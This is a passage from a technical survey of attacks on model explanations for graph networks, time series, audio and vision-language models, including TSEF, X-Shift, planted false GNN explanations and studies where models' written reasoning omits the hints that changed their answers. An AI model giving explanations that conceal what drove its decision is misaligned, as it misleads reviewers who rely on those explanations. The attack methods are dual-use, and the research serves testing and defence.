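2. For each group, the method builds a subgraph from the real edges in that group and all the possible edges in about 30% of the other groups.
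3. The network labels each subgraph, and the majority decides the label.
4. The explainer scores the edges of each subgraph that received the winning label. An edge gets a vote each time it scores in the top 30%. The k real edges with the most votes form the explanation.

The attacker can't affect which possible edges step 2 adds, so changing one edge of the graph alters only one subgraph. Changing M edges therefore changes any edge's vote count by at most M, and narrows the gap between two edges' vote counts by at most 2M.

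If an explanation has six edges and the defender wants at least two of them to remain, at most four edges from outside the explanation may overtake the second-ranked edge. These outside edges include missing edges that the attacker could add. If the second-ranked edge has 40 votes and the fifth-ranked outside edge has 27, the gap of 13 is enough to withstand six changes, because each change narrows it by at most two votes, or 12 in total. The label needs a similar margin. Unlike the guarantees from random smoothing for images, this guarantee holds with certainty, provided that the explainer always gives the same answer for the same subgraph.

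In the main example in the XGNNCert paper, the graphs contain a house shape with six edges. XGNNCert guarantees that at least two of these edges stay in the explanation after an average of up to 6.2 edge changes, whichever edges are changed. When the researchers ran their own 2024 attack with two edits, XGNNCert's explanations changed by 0% to 7% on five datasets, compared with 48% to 84% for V-InfoR, an earlier defence without a guarantee.

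The defence runs the explainer up to 70 times, although the runs can take place in parallel. It also needs a lot of memory, since the default settings would store roughly 21 million extra edge entries for a graph with 1,000 nodes. Without an attack, the defence lowered PGExplainer's accuracy only from 0.740 to 0.725 on the graphs with houses, but from 0.531 to 0.373 on a set of real molecules. The guarantee covers labels for whole graphs, not for single nodes.

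The explanation is hard to change partly because the graph's own edges have little influence on it, which is a less obvious drawback of the method. The graphs with houses have about 16 edges on average, and each edge can affect only one of the 70 subgraphs, so at least 54 subgraphs would stay the same if the graph had no edges. The votes depend mostly on the nodes' features and on edges that the method supplied. When the researchers left out the supplied edges, accuracy fell to 0.053.

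### Networks that explain themselves

Some graph networks include an explainer from the start. An extractor e selects part of the graph, and a classifier c sees only that part:

f(G) = c(e(G)).

This does not guarantee a faithful explanation, even though the classifier cannot use anything that the extractor left out. The extractor takes the whole graph as input, so it can compute the answer itself and encode it in what it passes to the classifier.

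Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, show that a graph neural network can give correct labels with uninformative explanations. In their example, graphs contain red and blue nodes, and the label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier uses the selected node's colour to give the right label every time. The explanation names only that node, which appears in every graph and so cannot distinguish between them. The researchers prove that several designs, including GSAT, can reach the best possible score with explanations like this.

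An attacker can deliberately train a network to give a false explanation by adding a penalty whenever the extractor selects anything other than the attacker's chosen nodes. Azzolin and colleagues attacked three designs on four datasets. In 11 of the 12 cases, the explanations matched the attacker's choice with an F1 score of at least 92% (100% is a perfect match). The score was 59% in the remaining case, a design called SMGNN on graphs of film reviews. On MUTAG, the attacked networks' accuracy stayed within 1.4 percentage points of that of networks that had not been attacked.

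Existing tests of faithfulness often missed false explanations. One common test keeps the explanation, replaces the rest of the graph with parts of another, and checks whether the prediction holds. It rejected 99% of the false explanations on MUTAG but at most 3% on the red and blue graphs. The researchers' own test, EST, which allows a wider range of changes, rejected 94% to 97% on MUTAG and 48% to 49% on the red and blue graphs. They also found that these false explanations can emerge without an attacker, so GSAT's original explanations in the 2024 attack may not have been faithful either.

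### When a changed graph deserves a changed explanation

In the example with account A, the attack meets the conditions on the original edges, the budget and the label, and changes half of the explanation. But the new explanation is correct, because the attack also changed which edges matter most to the decision. Removing the new explanatory edges, A–E and A–B, lowers the average to 1.5, and the network no longer flags A. Removing the original ones, A–B and A–C, leaves an average of 4.5, so the network still flags A.

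*ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses edges found by attack methods as explanations. In its example, a network approves a loan if the applicant has an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 but only three connections, so the network rejects her. A counterfactual explanation should show that one more connection would get her approved. The added edge changes the label here, but an edge can also affect how the network reaches a label without changing it.

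Even an unaltered graph can have several valid explanations because, as *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) points out, more than one subgraph can reproduce the same prediction. After the attack on account A, the original pair of edges and the new pair would each be enough to flag the account, so two explanations can differ completely without either being false.

Li and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the original explanatory edges in the graph. The original evidence is therefore still available, but the network may no longer rely on it. Their loss-based attack also favours new edges that count against the label, which may force the network to rely more on other edges. They measure how much the explanation changed, so their figure of 70% includes any changes that were justified.

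The GXAttack paper addresses the question more directly, but only hypothesises that small edits that preserve the prediction also preserve what the model has learned. The model's weights stay the same, but what determines its label for a particular node may change. The attack moved the predicted probability by 0.09 to 0.16 on average, so the edits affected something the network was using. Comparing explanations with the planted shape helps only if the network relies on that shape, and the attack may damage the shape.

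GEAttack largely avoids the difficulty because the added edges caused the wrong label, so an explanation that omits all of them misses the cause. If the attacker added several edges, some may have contributed little, and an explanation would be correct without those.

XGNNCert assumes that the original explanation should survive edits to the graph. This is reasonable for one or two irrelevant edits, but six new edges are enough to build a second house motif. If the label depends on whether the graph contains a house, the new house explains the label as well as the original does, yet the guarantee still requires some of the original edges to remain in the explanation.

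Most real graph datasets lack known explanations, so *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) proposes testing whether an explanation is sufficient and necessary. It is sufficient if the network gives the same label when it sees only the explanation, and necessary if removing the explanation changes the label. An attack study could apply both tests to the altered graph, once with the original explanatory edges and once with the new ones. If the original edges still matter more, the new explanation is wrong. Heo and colleagues ran a similar check on images, but neither Li and colleagues nor the GXAttack paper includes it in the main experiments. Since common tests missed the planted explanations on the red and blue graphs, researchers should try several ways of removing and replacing edges before trusting the result.

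## Experiments on time series and audio

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken over time, such as the voltage of a heartbeat or the readings from a wristband. When a model classifies a series with T time steps and D channels, a feature attribution scores each of the T × D readings. One second of a single-channel electrocardiogram (ECG) sampled 360 times a second gets 360 scores, and a 600-step recording from 17 motion sensors gets 10,200.

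Errors in these scores are much harder to see than errors in a heatmap of a photograph. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues therefore built artificial data for *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), in which they knew where the evidence was. Most of their series had 50 steps and 50 channels of random background. They added a constant to the informative readings for one class and subtracted it for the other. They tested ten explainers on four kinds of network across 70 datasets, and reported results only for networks that classified more than 95% of cases correctly.

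Even without an attacker, the explainers often found the right time steps but not the right channels. If one channel's reading at a time step scored high, nearly all the other readings at that step did too, whatever their values. For the LSTM, a network that reads a series one step at a time, removing the readings an explainer ranked highest did not clearly hurt accuracy more than removing readings at random. The type of network affected heatmap quality more than the explainer did. A convolutional network that treated the whole series as a picture produced cleaner heatmaps, so the problem lies partly in how the other networks process time.

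Ismail and colleagues proposed a correction that works with any of these explainers. It masks one time step at a time, recomputes the heatmap and adds up how much the scores changed. For the steps with the largest changes, it then masks one channel at a time in the same way. Each reading's final score is the total for its time step multiplied by the total for its channel. This improved the heatmaps substantially, but a series with 50 time steps and 50 channels could require more than 2,500 extra heatmaps.

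Models that monitor a continuous signal usually read it in overlapping windows. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) found that the heatmaps for overlapping windows can be inconsistent with each other.

### Forcing a class while keeping the explanation

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* presents an explanation-preserving attack called TSEF. In its opening example, a classifier correctly labels an ECG as normal. The attack changes the label to abnormal and makes the explanation highlight a section of the heartbeat that the attacker chose beforehand. Formally, the attacker looks for an altered series x′ that minimises

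distance between g(f, x′) and A′, with f(x′) = y′ and no reading changed by more than ε′,

where y′ is the class the attacker wants and A′ is the explanation the attacker wants, usually the one that a reviewer would expect.

The paper includes a theorem about why ordinary attacks give themselves away. An ordinary attack moves every reading a little in whichever direction favours the wrong class. Suppose the desired explanation covers a short region Ω of a series with d = T × D readings. After one such step of size ε, the expected sum of the absolute scores outside Ω is at least

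c × ε × (d − |Ω|),

where |Ω| is the number of readings in the region and c does not depend on d. If the step gives each outside reading an average score of 0.01, a 360-step heartbeat with a 60-step region ends up with a total of 3 outside the region. A 17-channel recording of 600 steps, with a region of 60 readings, ends up with about 101. Each stray score is tiny, but together they spread the explanation over the whole series.

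Much of this conclusion is built into the assumptions. The proof requires a fixed share of the outside scores to respond to the step by some minimum amount, however long the series is. This can't keep holding as the series gets longer if the explainer's absolute scores add up to a fixed total. The theorem also covers only a single step of an attack that ignores the explanation, and nothing in the proof is specific to time. The photographs that ADV² altered have far more values than any series in these experiments, yet the attack kept most heatmaps close to the originals. The theorem is therefore a reason to optimise for the explanation, but it does not prove that time series need a special method.

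### Choosing when and how to edit

TSEF works in two stages. The first learns a mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 for each reading, to find the parts of the series worth editing. It blanks out the readings with high mask values and checks whether this moves the prediction towards y′ and the explanation towards A′. One penalty discourages masks that cover too much of the series, and another discourages large differences between the mask values of neighbouring steps, so the mask tends to pick out a few connected stretches.

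The second stage edits those stretches. A Fourier transform F rewrites a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies. TSEF multiplies the strength of each wave by a number between 0 and 2, then converts the result back into readings:

x′ = F⁻¹(F(M × x) × filter) + (1 − M) × x.

A value of 1 leaves a frequency alone, 0 removes it and 2 doubles it. The edit therefore changes trends and rhythms instead of adding unrelated noise to each reading. Changing a wave's strength affects the whole length of the series, so under the formula some of the edit can spill outside the selected stretches, although the paper describes it as confined to them. At the end of each round, TSEF clips the result to stay within the budget. By default it runs for 100 rounds, each with 10 updates to the mask and 20 to the filter.

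### Results on six datasets

The main experiments attacked a transformer classifier and three explainers: integrated gradients, TimeX and TimeX++. The last two train a second network to produce a mask that marks the important part of a series. The attack could change each reading by at most 10% of the difference between the series' highest and lowest values.

Three of the six datasets are artificial, so the researchers knew which readings determined the class and used them as A′. In LowVar, for example, these are a stretch of unusually steady readings. For the ECG data, A′ was the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each heartbeat. Cardiologists examine it to diagnose bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical signal. The other two datasets, PAM (physical activities) and Epilepsy (brain recordings), have no known explanations, so A′ was the 10% of readings ranked highest in the explanation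 before the attack.

The table gives results for TimeX++. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard attack designed to produce a wrong class without controlling the explanation. Success is the share of series that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen class. Alignment is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 when every reading in A′ scores higher than every reading outside it.

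| Dataset | PGD: success | PGD: alignment | ADV²: alignment | TSEF: success | TSEF: alignment | Random changes: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar | 0.846 | 0.258 | 0.617 | 0.848 | 0.845 | 0.786 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.502 | 0.465 | 0.533 | 0.568 | 0.577 | 0.471 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.745 | 0.484 | 0.630 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.452 |
| ECG | 0.946 | 0.639 | 0.705 | 0.951 | 0.713 | 0.636 |
| PAM | 0.597 | 0.696 | 0.820 | 0.614 | 0.876 | not reported |
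| Epilepsy | 0.191 | 0.658 | 0.837 | 0.199 | 0.912 | not reported |

The clearest evidence comes from LowVar. PGD and TSEF forced the chosen wrong class equally often, but PGD scattered the explanation while TSEF kept it on the expected region. Random changes almost never produced the chosen class, and the explanation's alignment with the expected region was 0.786. A reviewer comparing explanations with that region would therefore find TSEF's output slightly more convincing than a series with harmless noise.

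On the ECG data, the ordinary PGD attack disturbed the explanation much less, leaving it about as well aligned with the QRS complex as random changes did. A check of that alignment would therefore have missed PGD as well as TSEF. TSEF raised alignment by only 0.074 over PGD, and ADV², an attack adapted from images, achieved most of that gain.

The mask and filter help more in some settings than in others. On SeqComb-MV, success fell from 0.789 to 0.491 without the mask and to 0.678 without the filter. But when TimesFM 2.5, a large pretrained time series model, replaced the transformer, ADV², which simply adds the explanation to the attack's objective, reached an alignment of 0.776 on LowVar, close to TSEF's 0.795.

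The averages also don't show how often both parts of the attack worked on the same series. On Epilepsy, the researchers tried to make the classifier miss seizures, but the classifier still detected about 80% of them. The alignment figures appear to cover every attacked series, including the failures, because random changes also have alignment scores even though they hardly ever succeed. If all the failures had perfect alignment, the successful attacks would need to average only 0.56 to give the reported 0.912. A fairer measure would be the share of series in which the class changed and the alignment stayed above a set threshold.

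The researchers also used the explainer's original output as A′ on three datasets, including LowVar. This represents an auditor who has no independent knowledge of the right answer and checks only whether the explanation has changed. TSEF changed the class of 88% of LowVar series with an alignment of 0.834, while PGD changed the class of 86% with an alignment of 0.254.

### Would a clinician notice?

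TSEF needs the gradients of both the classifier and the explainer. To test this dependence, the researchers built attacks against one classifier and explainer, then tried the altered series on a pair trained separately. On LowVar, attacks designed for TimeX++ produced the chosen class 67% of the time on the TimeX pair, but alignment was only 0.361. In the other direction, the figures were 68% and 0.422. The wrong prediction therefore transferred fairly well, but the explanation's alignment was mostly lost. Because explainers such as LIME provide no gradient, the paper excludes them from its direct attack.

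TSEF's limit on changes is large by the standards of image attacks. It is more than three times a limit of 8/255 per pixel, which is about 3% of the range. On standard ECG paper, where 1 millivolt is 10 mm high, the attacker can move any point of a heartbeat that spans 1.5 millivolts by up to 1.5 mm. Cardiologists can treat a sustained shift of 1 mm in one part of the tracing as a sign of a heart attack, so a change of that size could matter to them. The QRS spike also sets the range for the entire heartbeat, so the attacker can change the flat sections by the same amount, even though changes are easier to see there.

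*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025), which concerns attacks on forecasts, measures the attacker's budget differently, by counting the time steps changed and scaling the size of each change to the variance of the series. Adding a limit on the number of steps to TSEF's budget would be useful, because a brief disturbance can more easily be mistaken for a loose electrode than a long disturbance can.

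The TSEF experiments did not include human readers. An earlier attack by Han and colleagues, which changed only the prediction, made a classifier mistake normal ECGs for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in 74% of the tracings tested. Medical Xpress (2020) reported a figure of 1.4% for two clinicians, who were much harder to fool. It also noted that an attacker would need direct access to the data, which is unlikely with a real device such as a smartphone.

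Keeping the explanation in the expected place could work against the attacker. Bundle branch block widens the QRS complex. If TSEF makes a classifier report this condition in a healthy heart, a heatmap that highlights the QRS complex will direct a cardiologist to a spike of normal width. The attack is more dangerous where software or a non-specialist checks only whether the heatmap looks familiar.

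### An earlier test with singing

The TSEF paper describes itself as the first assessment of the adversarial robustness of time series explainers. Sound is also a time series, and Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022) had already used adversarial inputs to test an explainer on audio in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*. Their paper expanded on a conference paper by Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*. Both studies tried to change only the prediction, not the explanation, so TSEF can be the first only if "adversarial robustness" means resistance to attacks that target the explainer as well.

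The audio model classified 1.6-second excerpts of songs by whether they contained singing. The researchers altered excerpts until the classification changed, then used LIME to explain the new classification. LIME divided the spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies are present at each moment, into 20 rectangles and ranked them. If the three highest-ranked rectangles explained the wrong classification, applying the alteration to those three alone should have been enough to reproduce it.

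When Praher and colleagues altered the spectrogram directly, the three rectangles reproduced 41% of the changes from "no singing" to "singing" and 32% of those in the other direction. When they altered the sound wave instead, the figures were 53% and 21%. Choosing the rectangles where the alteration was strongest worked better for almost any number of rectangles, but a real user could not do this because it requires knowing what the attacker changed.

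This comparison is a somewhat unfair test of LIME, which is meant to explain why the model now detects singing. Some of the reasons may have been in the excerpt before the attack, and the attacker may only have tipped a close decision. A second experiment reduces this problem by using excerpts in which altering a single rectangle was enough to change the model's answer. LIME ranked that rectangle first in fewer than half of the cases, which is well above the 5% expected from guessing but too low to detect tampering reliably.

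LIME's fidelity score, which measures how well its simple linear model matches the model being explained, was only slightly higher on average when LIME found the right rectangle than when it missed, so the score gave little warning of a miss. LIME found the cause when the researchers drew conspicuous shapes on the spectrogram. A demonstration with obvious changes can therefore make an explainer look more reliable than it is, and an attacker may escape notice without deliberately fooling the explainer.

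### Moving the explanation without changing the sound

Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, attacked the Grad-CAM and LRP explanations of three networks that detect AI-generated songs. For 100 recordings, they searched for inaudible changes that would shift the heatmap without changing the label.

To limit what a listener would hear, they used psychoacoustic masking, in which a louder sound hides a quieter one close to it in frequency. The attack estimates a threshold T(x) from the original recording and penalises only the part of the added sound that rises above it:

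average of max(0, loudness of the change − T(x))².

Both terms are in decibels. If the threshold at some frequency is 40 decibels, a change of 38 adds no penalty and a change of 43 adds 9. A separate limit restricts how much the sound wave can change. This approach is closer to a listener's experience than the single limit on every value used in image attacks.

Automatic ratings suggest that it worked. On PESQ, a sound quality scale that runs from −0.5 to 4.5, the median scores for the three networks were between 3.77 and 4.43, compared with about 2.8 for an ordinary PGD attack on the explanation. But PESQ was designed for telephone speech rather than songs, and the study did not report a listening test. Rock and electronic music were easier to attack than quiet classical recordings, probably because dense sound hides changes better.

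The evidence that explanations moved is harder to assess. For each recording, the researchers calculated

fragility = (1 − (C + K)/2) × Q,

where C is the cosine similarity between the old and new heatmaps, K is the overlap between their top-ranked parts, and Q is sound quality from 0 to 1. The score is zero if the label changes. With C = 0.4, K = 0.2 and Q = 0.9, it is 0.63. The results then convert these scores into ranks, which identify the Audio Spectrogram Transformer as the easiest network to attack and SpecTTTra as the hardest. Ranks cannot show whether an explanation moved a lot or a little. Kitłowski and colleagues also include average heatmaps that look different after the attack, but no comparison with equally quiet random noise. Their study establishes a sensible way to run an explanation-only attack on sound, with weaker evidence of how much damage it does.

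### Forecasts, live signals and defences

These experiments all concern classifiers. A forecasting model has no label to hold fixed, so an attack on the explanation alone would have to keep the forecast within a tolerance. For example, it could keep a forecast of electricity demand within 1% of its original value while shifting the explanation from temperature to the day of the week. The attacks in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) and *INTARG* (2026) are designed to change the forecast, and their objectives don't include its explanation.

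Both works nevertheless identify obstacles to attacking live explanations. Many forecasting attacks treat each window of data separately. If a window holds ten readings and moves forward one step at a time, a single reading appears in ten windows, and the attack may assign it ten different values. Such an attack is impossible on a real sensor, which records one value at each moment. *INTARG* addresses real-time attacks, in which the attacker must act before later readings arrive. TSEF uses the complete series to choose its mask and filter, so it would need substantial changes to work on a live heart monitor.

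Overlapping windows might also help a defender, who could check whether the same reading receives similar scores in each window. But explanations can differ between windows without any attack, so the defender would first have to measure how much they normally differ. Explanation-only attacks on ECGs and other non-audio sensor data also remain untested, although TSEF could be adapted for them by setting y′ to the original class.

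Neither the TSEF experiments nor those on AI-generated songs test a defence. An easy defence to try would be filtering out rapid fluctuations before classification, which might remove some of the sound that the audio attack adds. TSEF can also alter slow trends, so a test would have to include an attacker who knows about the filter and edits only the frequencies it lets through.

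## Experiments on vision-language models

A vision-language model takes both pictures and text as input. Some answer questions about a picture in sentences. CLIP, an older and simpler design, scores how well a phrase fits a picture. The most direct attempt to falsify an explanation of a vision-language model without changing the model's prediction targeted CLIP.

### How CLIP produces a heatmap

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into an embedding, and the other turns a phrase into an embedding of the same length. Training gives matching pictures and captions similar embeddings and pushes mismatched ones apart. To classify a picture, CLIP scales the embeddings to length 1 and computes

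s = z_picture · z_phrase

for each candidate phrase, such as "bench" or "cat". The phrase with the highest similarity is the prediction, and a softmax function turns the similarities into probabilities.

CLIP's vision transformers also produce an embedding for each patch of the picture. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest heatmap, which is made by computing each patch's similarity to the phrase, arranging the results in a grid, enlarging the grid to the size of the picture and rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1. With patches 32 pixels wide, a 224 × 224 picture gives a 7 × 7 grid. The method needs neither gradients nor altered copies of the picture.

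The heatmap is structurally weak because it is only loosely tied to the prediction. These transformers take the embedding of the whole image from a separate summary token, so the final patch embeddings play no part in the prediction. The patches affect it only by influencing the summary token in earlier layers.

### Pulling patches towards another phrase

X-Shift, the attack that Babadi and Karimipour present in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, tries to exploit this looseness. In one example CLIP recognises a bench, and the attacker wants the explanation to point to "ground". The main part of the loss is

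−(average similarity to "ground" of the K patches closest to it) + α × (average similarity to "ground" of the other patches).

Minimising the first term makes a few patches resemble "ground" more and the rest resemble it less. A second term is the ordinary classification loss for "bench", which keeps "bench" as the prediction. Two more terms push every patch to match "ground" better than any other label and control how widely the heatmap spreads. After each step, the attack keeps the k largest changes to the picture and undoes the others. The paper gives no value for k.

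Anyone reproducing the attack would first have to correct the formulas. The printed update increases the loss instead of reducing it, and minimising the term meant to sharpen the heatmap would spread the heatmap out.

### How far the heatmaps moved

Babadi and Karimipour tested three CLIP models on ImageNet and on two collections of captioned photographs, MS-COCO and Flickr30k. The table shows the overlap (Jaccard index) between the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack, where 1 means no change.

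| Dataset | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.487 | 0.450 | 0.551 |
| MS-COCO | 0.611 | 0.556 | 0.583 |
| Flickr30k | 0.841 | 0.867 | 0.727 |

These numbers overstate the effect. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 0.45 still share 62% of their patches. The attack therefore replaced 29 to 38% of the top patches on ImageNet and 7 to 16% on Flickr30k. The paper does not compare the attack with random noise, so ordinary instability may account for part of these replacements.

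It is also unclear how much the attack would mislead someone checking the prediction. The paper measures overlap on the heatmap for the "target concept", a term it uses elsewhere for the attacker's phrase. Someone asking why CLIP chose "bench" would look at the heatmap for "bench", and that heatmap could have moved by a different amount.

No predicted probability changed by more than 0.004 in these tests, but the labels may still have changed. In the same paper, ordinary attacks that changed the label moved the probabilities by only 0.0014 to 0.0061. This is probably because the paper's formula for the prediction omits CLIP's temperature, a small number that normally divides the similarities and so magnifies the differences between them. Without it, each of 80 labels would have a probability of about 0.0125, and raising one similarity by 0.1 would add only 0.0013. The share of pictures that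 kept their label would settle the question, but the results by dataset don't include it.

The heatmaps changed most for the two smaller models on ImageNet, but the similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered pictures also fell to about 0.81 in these cases. It stayed at 0.93 or above in the other seven combinations of model and dataset.

The researchers removed parts of the loss to see what each contributed. The overlap was 0.786 with the full loss and 0.724 without the main explanation term, so the heatmap changed more without it, although the paper describes this version as barely altering the explanation. Without the term, the patches were slightly less similar to the target phrase, which suggests that the term helps to steer the heatmap but isn't needed to change it.

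### What the attacker needs

X-Shift needs white-box access by the usual definition, because every step uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and computing that gradient requires backpropagating through the model's weights. The paper nevertheless calls it a grey-box attack and says that it requires no access to the model's parameters or architecture. Anyone can get white-box access to CLIP by downloading its weights, but outsiders would not have it for a company's private model.

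To attack a private model, the attacker would have to alter the picture using a public model and hope that the effect carried over. How well this works depends on the public model. Pictures altered to attack ViT-B/32 had almost as strong an effect on the other two models, with an overlap of 0.58 on ViT-B/32 and 0.59 and 0.63 on the others. Pictures altered to attack ViT-L/14 had a much weaker effect elsewhere, with an overlap of 0.47 on that model but 0.78 and 0.86 on the others. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that several earlier attacks shifted the heatmap of the CLIP network used to build them, but that the shift largely disappeared on a second CLIP network. The paper's own attack still drew the second network's heatmap away from the main object.

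Babadi and Karimipour also compared X-Shift with standard attacks on the prediction, apparently using one picture per model. The standard attacks could change each pixel value by up to 128/255, and X-Shift by up to 4/255. All the standard attacks changed the label, while X-Shift kept it. But the standard attacks moved the heatmaps further, with overlaps of 0.06 to 0.38 on ViT-B/32 compared with 0.50 for X-Shift. An explanation-only attack with the same pixel limit, such as the one by Dombrowski and colleagues, would have been a more informative comparison.

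The paper states that people cannot see the changes, but it reports no test with viewers. The pixel limit of 4/255 supports this claim for the two pictures in the comparison. The paper gives neither a pixel limit nor the number of altered values for its main results.

### Heatmaps that highlight the background anyway

Babadi and Karimipour describe the patch heatmaps as faithful before the attack, but Li and colleagues had found that CLIP's raw heatmaps tend to highlight the background instead of the named object and show scattered bright spots elsewhere. They attribute the background highlighting to attention layers that link patches to unrelated regions. The bright spots appear even when the text prompt is empty, so they can't be evidence for any particular label.

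Their correction, CLIP Surgery, needs no retraining. It makes each image patch draw on similar patches, bypasses layers that pull the features away from the final prediction, and subtracts what the heatmaps for different phrases have in common. This raised the overlap between heatmaps and objects by 22 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model, when averaged over several datasets.

In the X-Shift examples, the heatmap moves to the ground, a wall or the background. Given these findings, a reviewer who saw such a heatmap could not tell whether someone had attacked the picture or CLIP had made its usual error. A stronger test would move a corrected heatmap from one object to another in the same picture.

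### Justifications in words

Some attacks on vision-language models remove the explanation instead of falsifying it. *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image* (2024) altered images to mislead models that write out their reasoning before answering. The most effective attack made the models skip the reasoning.

*Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (Yeh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) targets the justification more directly. The models it tests, built on the small language model DistilGPT2, answer a question about a picture and give a reason. One attack replaces words in the question with near-synonyms. When the researchers asked whether a room was "neat" instead of "clean", the answer was still yes, but the reason became "there is a toilet and a sink". The other attack erases an object from the picture. The researchers erased the people from a colour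 photograph of a man in modern clothes and asked whether the photograph was old. The answer was still no, but the reason became "it is in black and white".

Both reasons are bad, and the second is false. The average results are harder to interpret, because the attacks also made the answers less accurate. The second attack is designed to erase something that the human-written explanation mentions, but the scores appear to compare the model's reasons with human explanations of the original picture. If so, a justified change in the model's reasons would count as damage. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (2019) points out that even a real contradiction doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. A model that decides inconsistently could describe each decision accurately.

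Yeh and colleagues left large models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL to future work. The closest experiment on newer models, in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), changes a model's confidence score instead of its written reason. The attack adjusts a picture step by step, keeping only versions that leave the answer unchanged, and lowers the confidence score when the answer is right and raises it when the answer is wrong. An attack on written reasons could use the same design but measure how much the reason changes instead of the confidence score.

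Other recent attacks change both the text and the conclusion. The attack in *When Background Matters* (2026) makes medical models describe a scan's clinical features differently, although they still recognise the type of scan, such as a mammogram. *ReShift* (2026) uses a backdoor to make a model's reasoning start correctly and then drift towards an answer the attacker chose.

### Dividing the credit between picture and text

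When a prediction depends on a picture and a sentence, an explanation can also report how much each contributed. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, do this by replacing one or both with generated alternatives. If v is the model's score, the credits are

picture = v(real picture only) − v(neither)

text = v(real text only) − v(neither)

interaction = v(both) − v(real picture only) − v(real text only) + v(neither).

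Suppose a model gives a meme a score of 0.9 for being hateful. The score is 0.2 with only the real picture, 0.3 with only the real text and 0.1 with neither. Subtracting the 0.1 baseline gives the picture 0.1 and the text 0.2. The remaining 0.5, which is most of the score, comes from the interaction between them. When the researchers tested the method on classifiers they had deliberately biased towards pictures or text, it identified the dominant source for every input tested.

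Nobody tried to mislead the method in those experiments, but it has a weakness similar to SHAP's, because whoever chooses the replacements can affect the result. If a different replacement picture raised the "neither" score to 0.2, the real picture's credit would fall to zero, even though the model and the meme had not changed.

Attention maps are another way to see which parts of a picture a model used, but they are a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.001) between how concentrated attention was and whether the answer was correct. Hiding the 30% of image patches that received the most attention still lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, so the maps do locate evidence the model uses.

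### When the picture and the words disagree

A written explanation can leave out what misled the model. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) planted hints in the text, such as a suggested answer, and in the picture, such as a thicker box around one object. The models' written reasoning mentioned the visual hints less often than the textual ones.

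Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, combined the two kinds of hint. They used 50 pictures of coloured polygons about which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly without hints. When marks in the picture pointed to a wrong answer, the model gave that answer 44 times, and 40 of those explanations did not mention the marks. When the researchers also added a misleading sentence, the model gave the wrong answer 49 times, but only six explanations mentioned neither hint. Disclosure rose mainly because explanations mentioned the sentence; 35 mentioned only the sentence, and just eight mentioned the marks.

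Results for current commercial models varied by task. GPT-6 Luna followed the hints on 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity and never mentioned them, but it followed them on none of the 48 questions about recoloured photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon questions and mentioned a hint every time. Asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B for evidence first reduced the number of wrong answers that mentioned no hint from six to zero on 40 polygon pictures, but the model still gave 39 wrong answers.

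These tests resemble explanation-preserving attacks because the answer changes and the explanation often doesn't mention the cause. The attacker doesn't need gradients or invisible changes, but a reviewer could spot the marks by looking at the picture.

Heatmaps and text can also conflict without any hint. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to find differences between two nearly identical pictures. Sometimes the attention map highlighted the right spot but the text described the wrong change. GLM-4.5V detected a difference 92.5% of the time, but its reasoning scored only 58.3% for agreement with what the pictures contained. Conversely, *VIGOR* (2026) reports models that gave a correct description while highlighting the wrong region or only part of the right one. A conflict between heatmap and text is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

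Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, changed one clinical detail in a model's own written reasoning about a scan, then had the model continue to a yes-or-no answer. When the edit implied a different answer, LLaVA-Med's answer followed it 73.5% of the time and MedGemma's 61.6%. When the edit swapped left and right, their answers followed it 17.2% and 47.4% of the time, though these figures come from only 29 and 38 cases. Someone able to rewrite LLaVA-Med's reasoning could therefore often change the stated side without changing the answer, and a conflict over left and right could be especially harmful in medicine.

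Showing a heatmap next to the text might help a reader catch such a change. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested this combination with 85 doctors and medical students reading chest X-rays. When the AI's advice was wrong, they were 7.3 percentage points more accurate with both explanations than with the text alone. The errors in that study were made by the model itself, not caused by an attack. An attacker could try to make the heatmap and the text support the same false reason, but X-Shift changes only the heatmap, and the attacks by Yeh and colleagues target only the text.

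## Experiments on reinforcement learning agents

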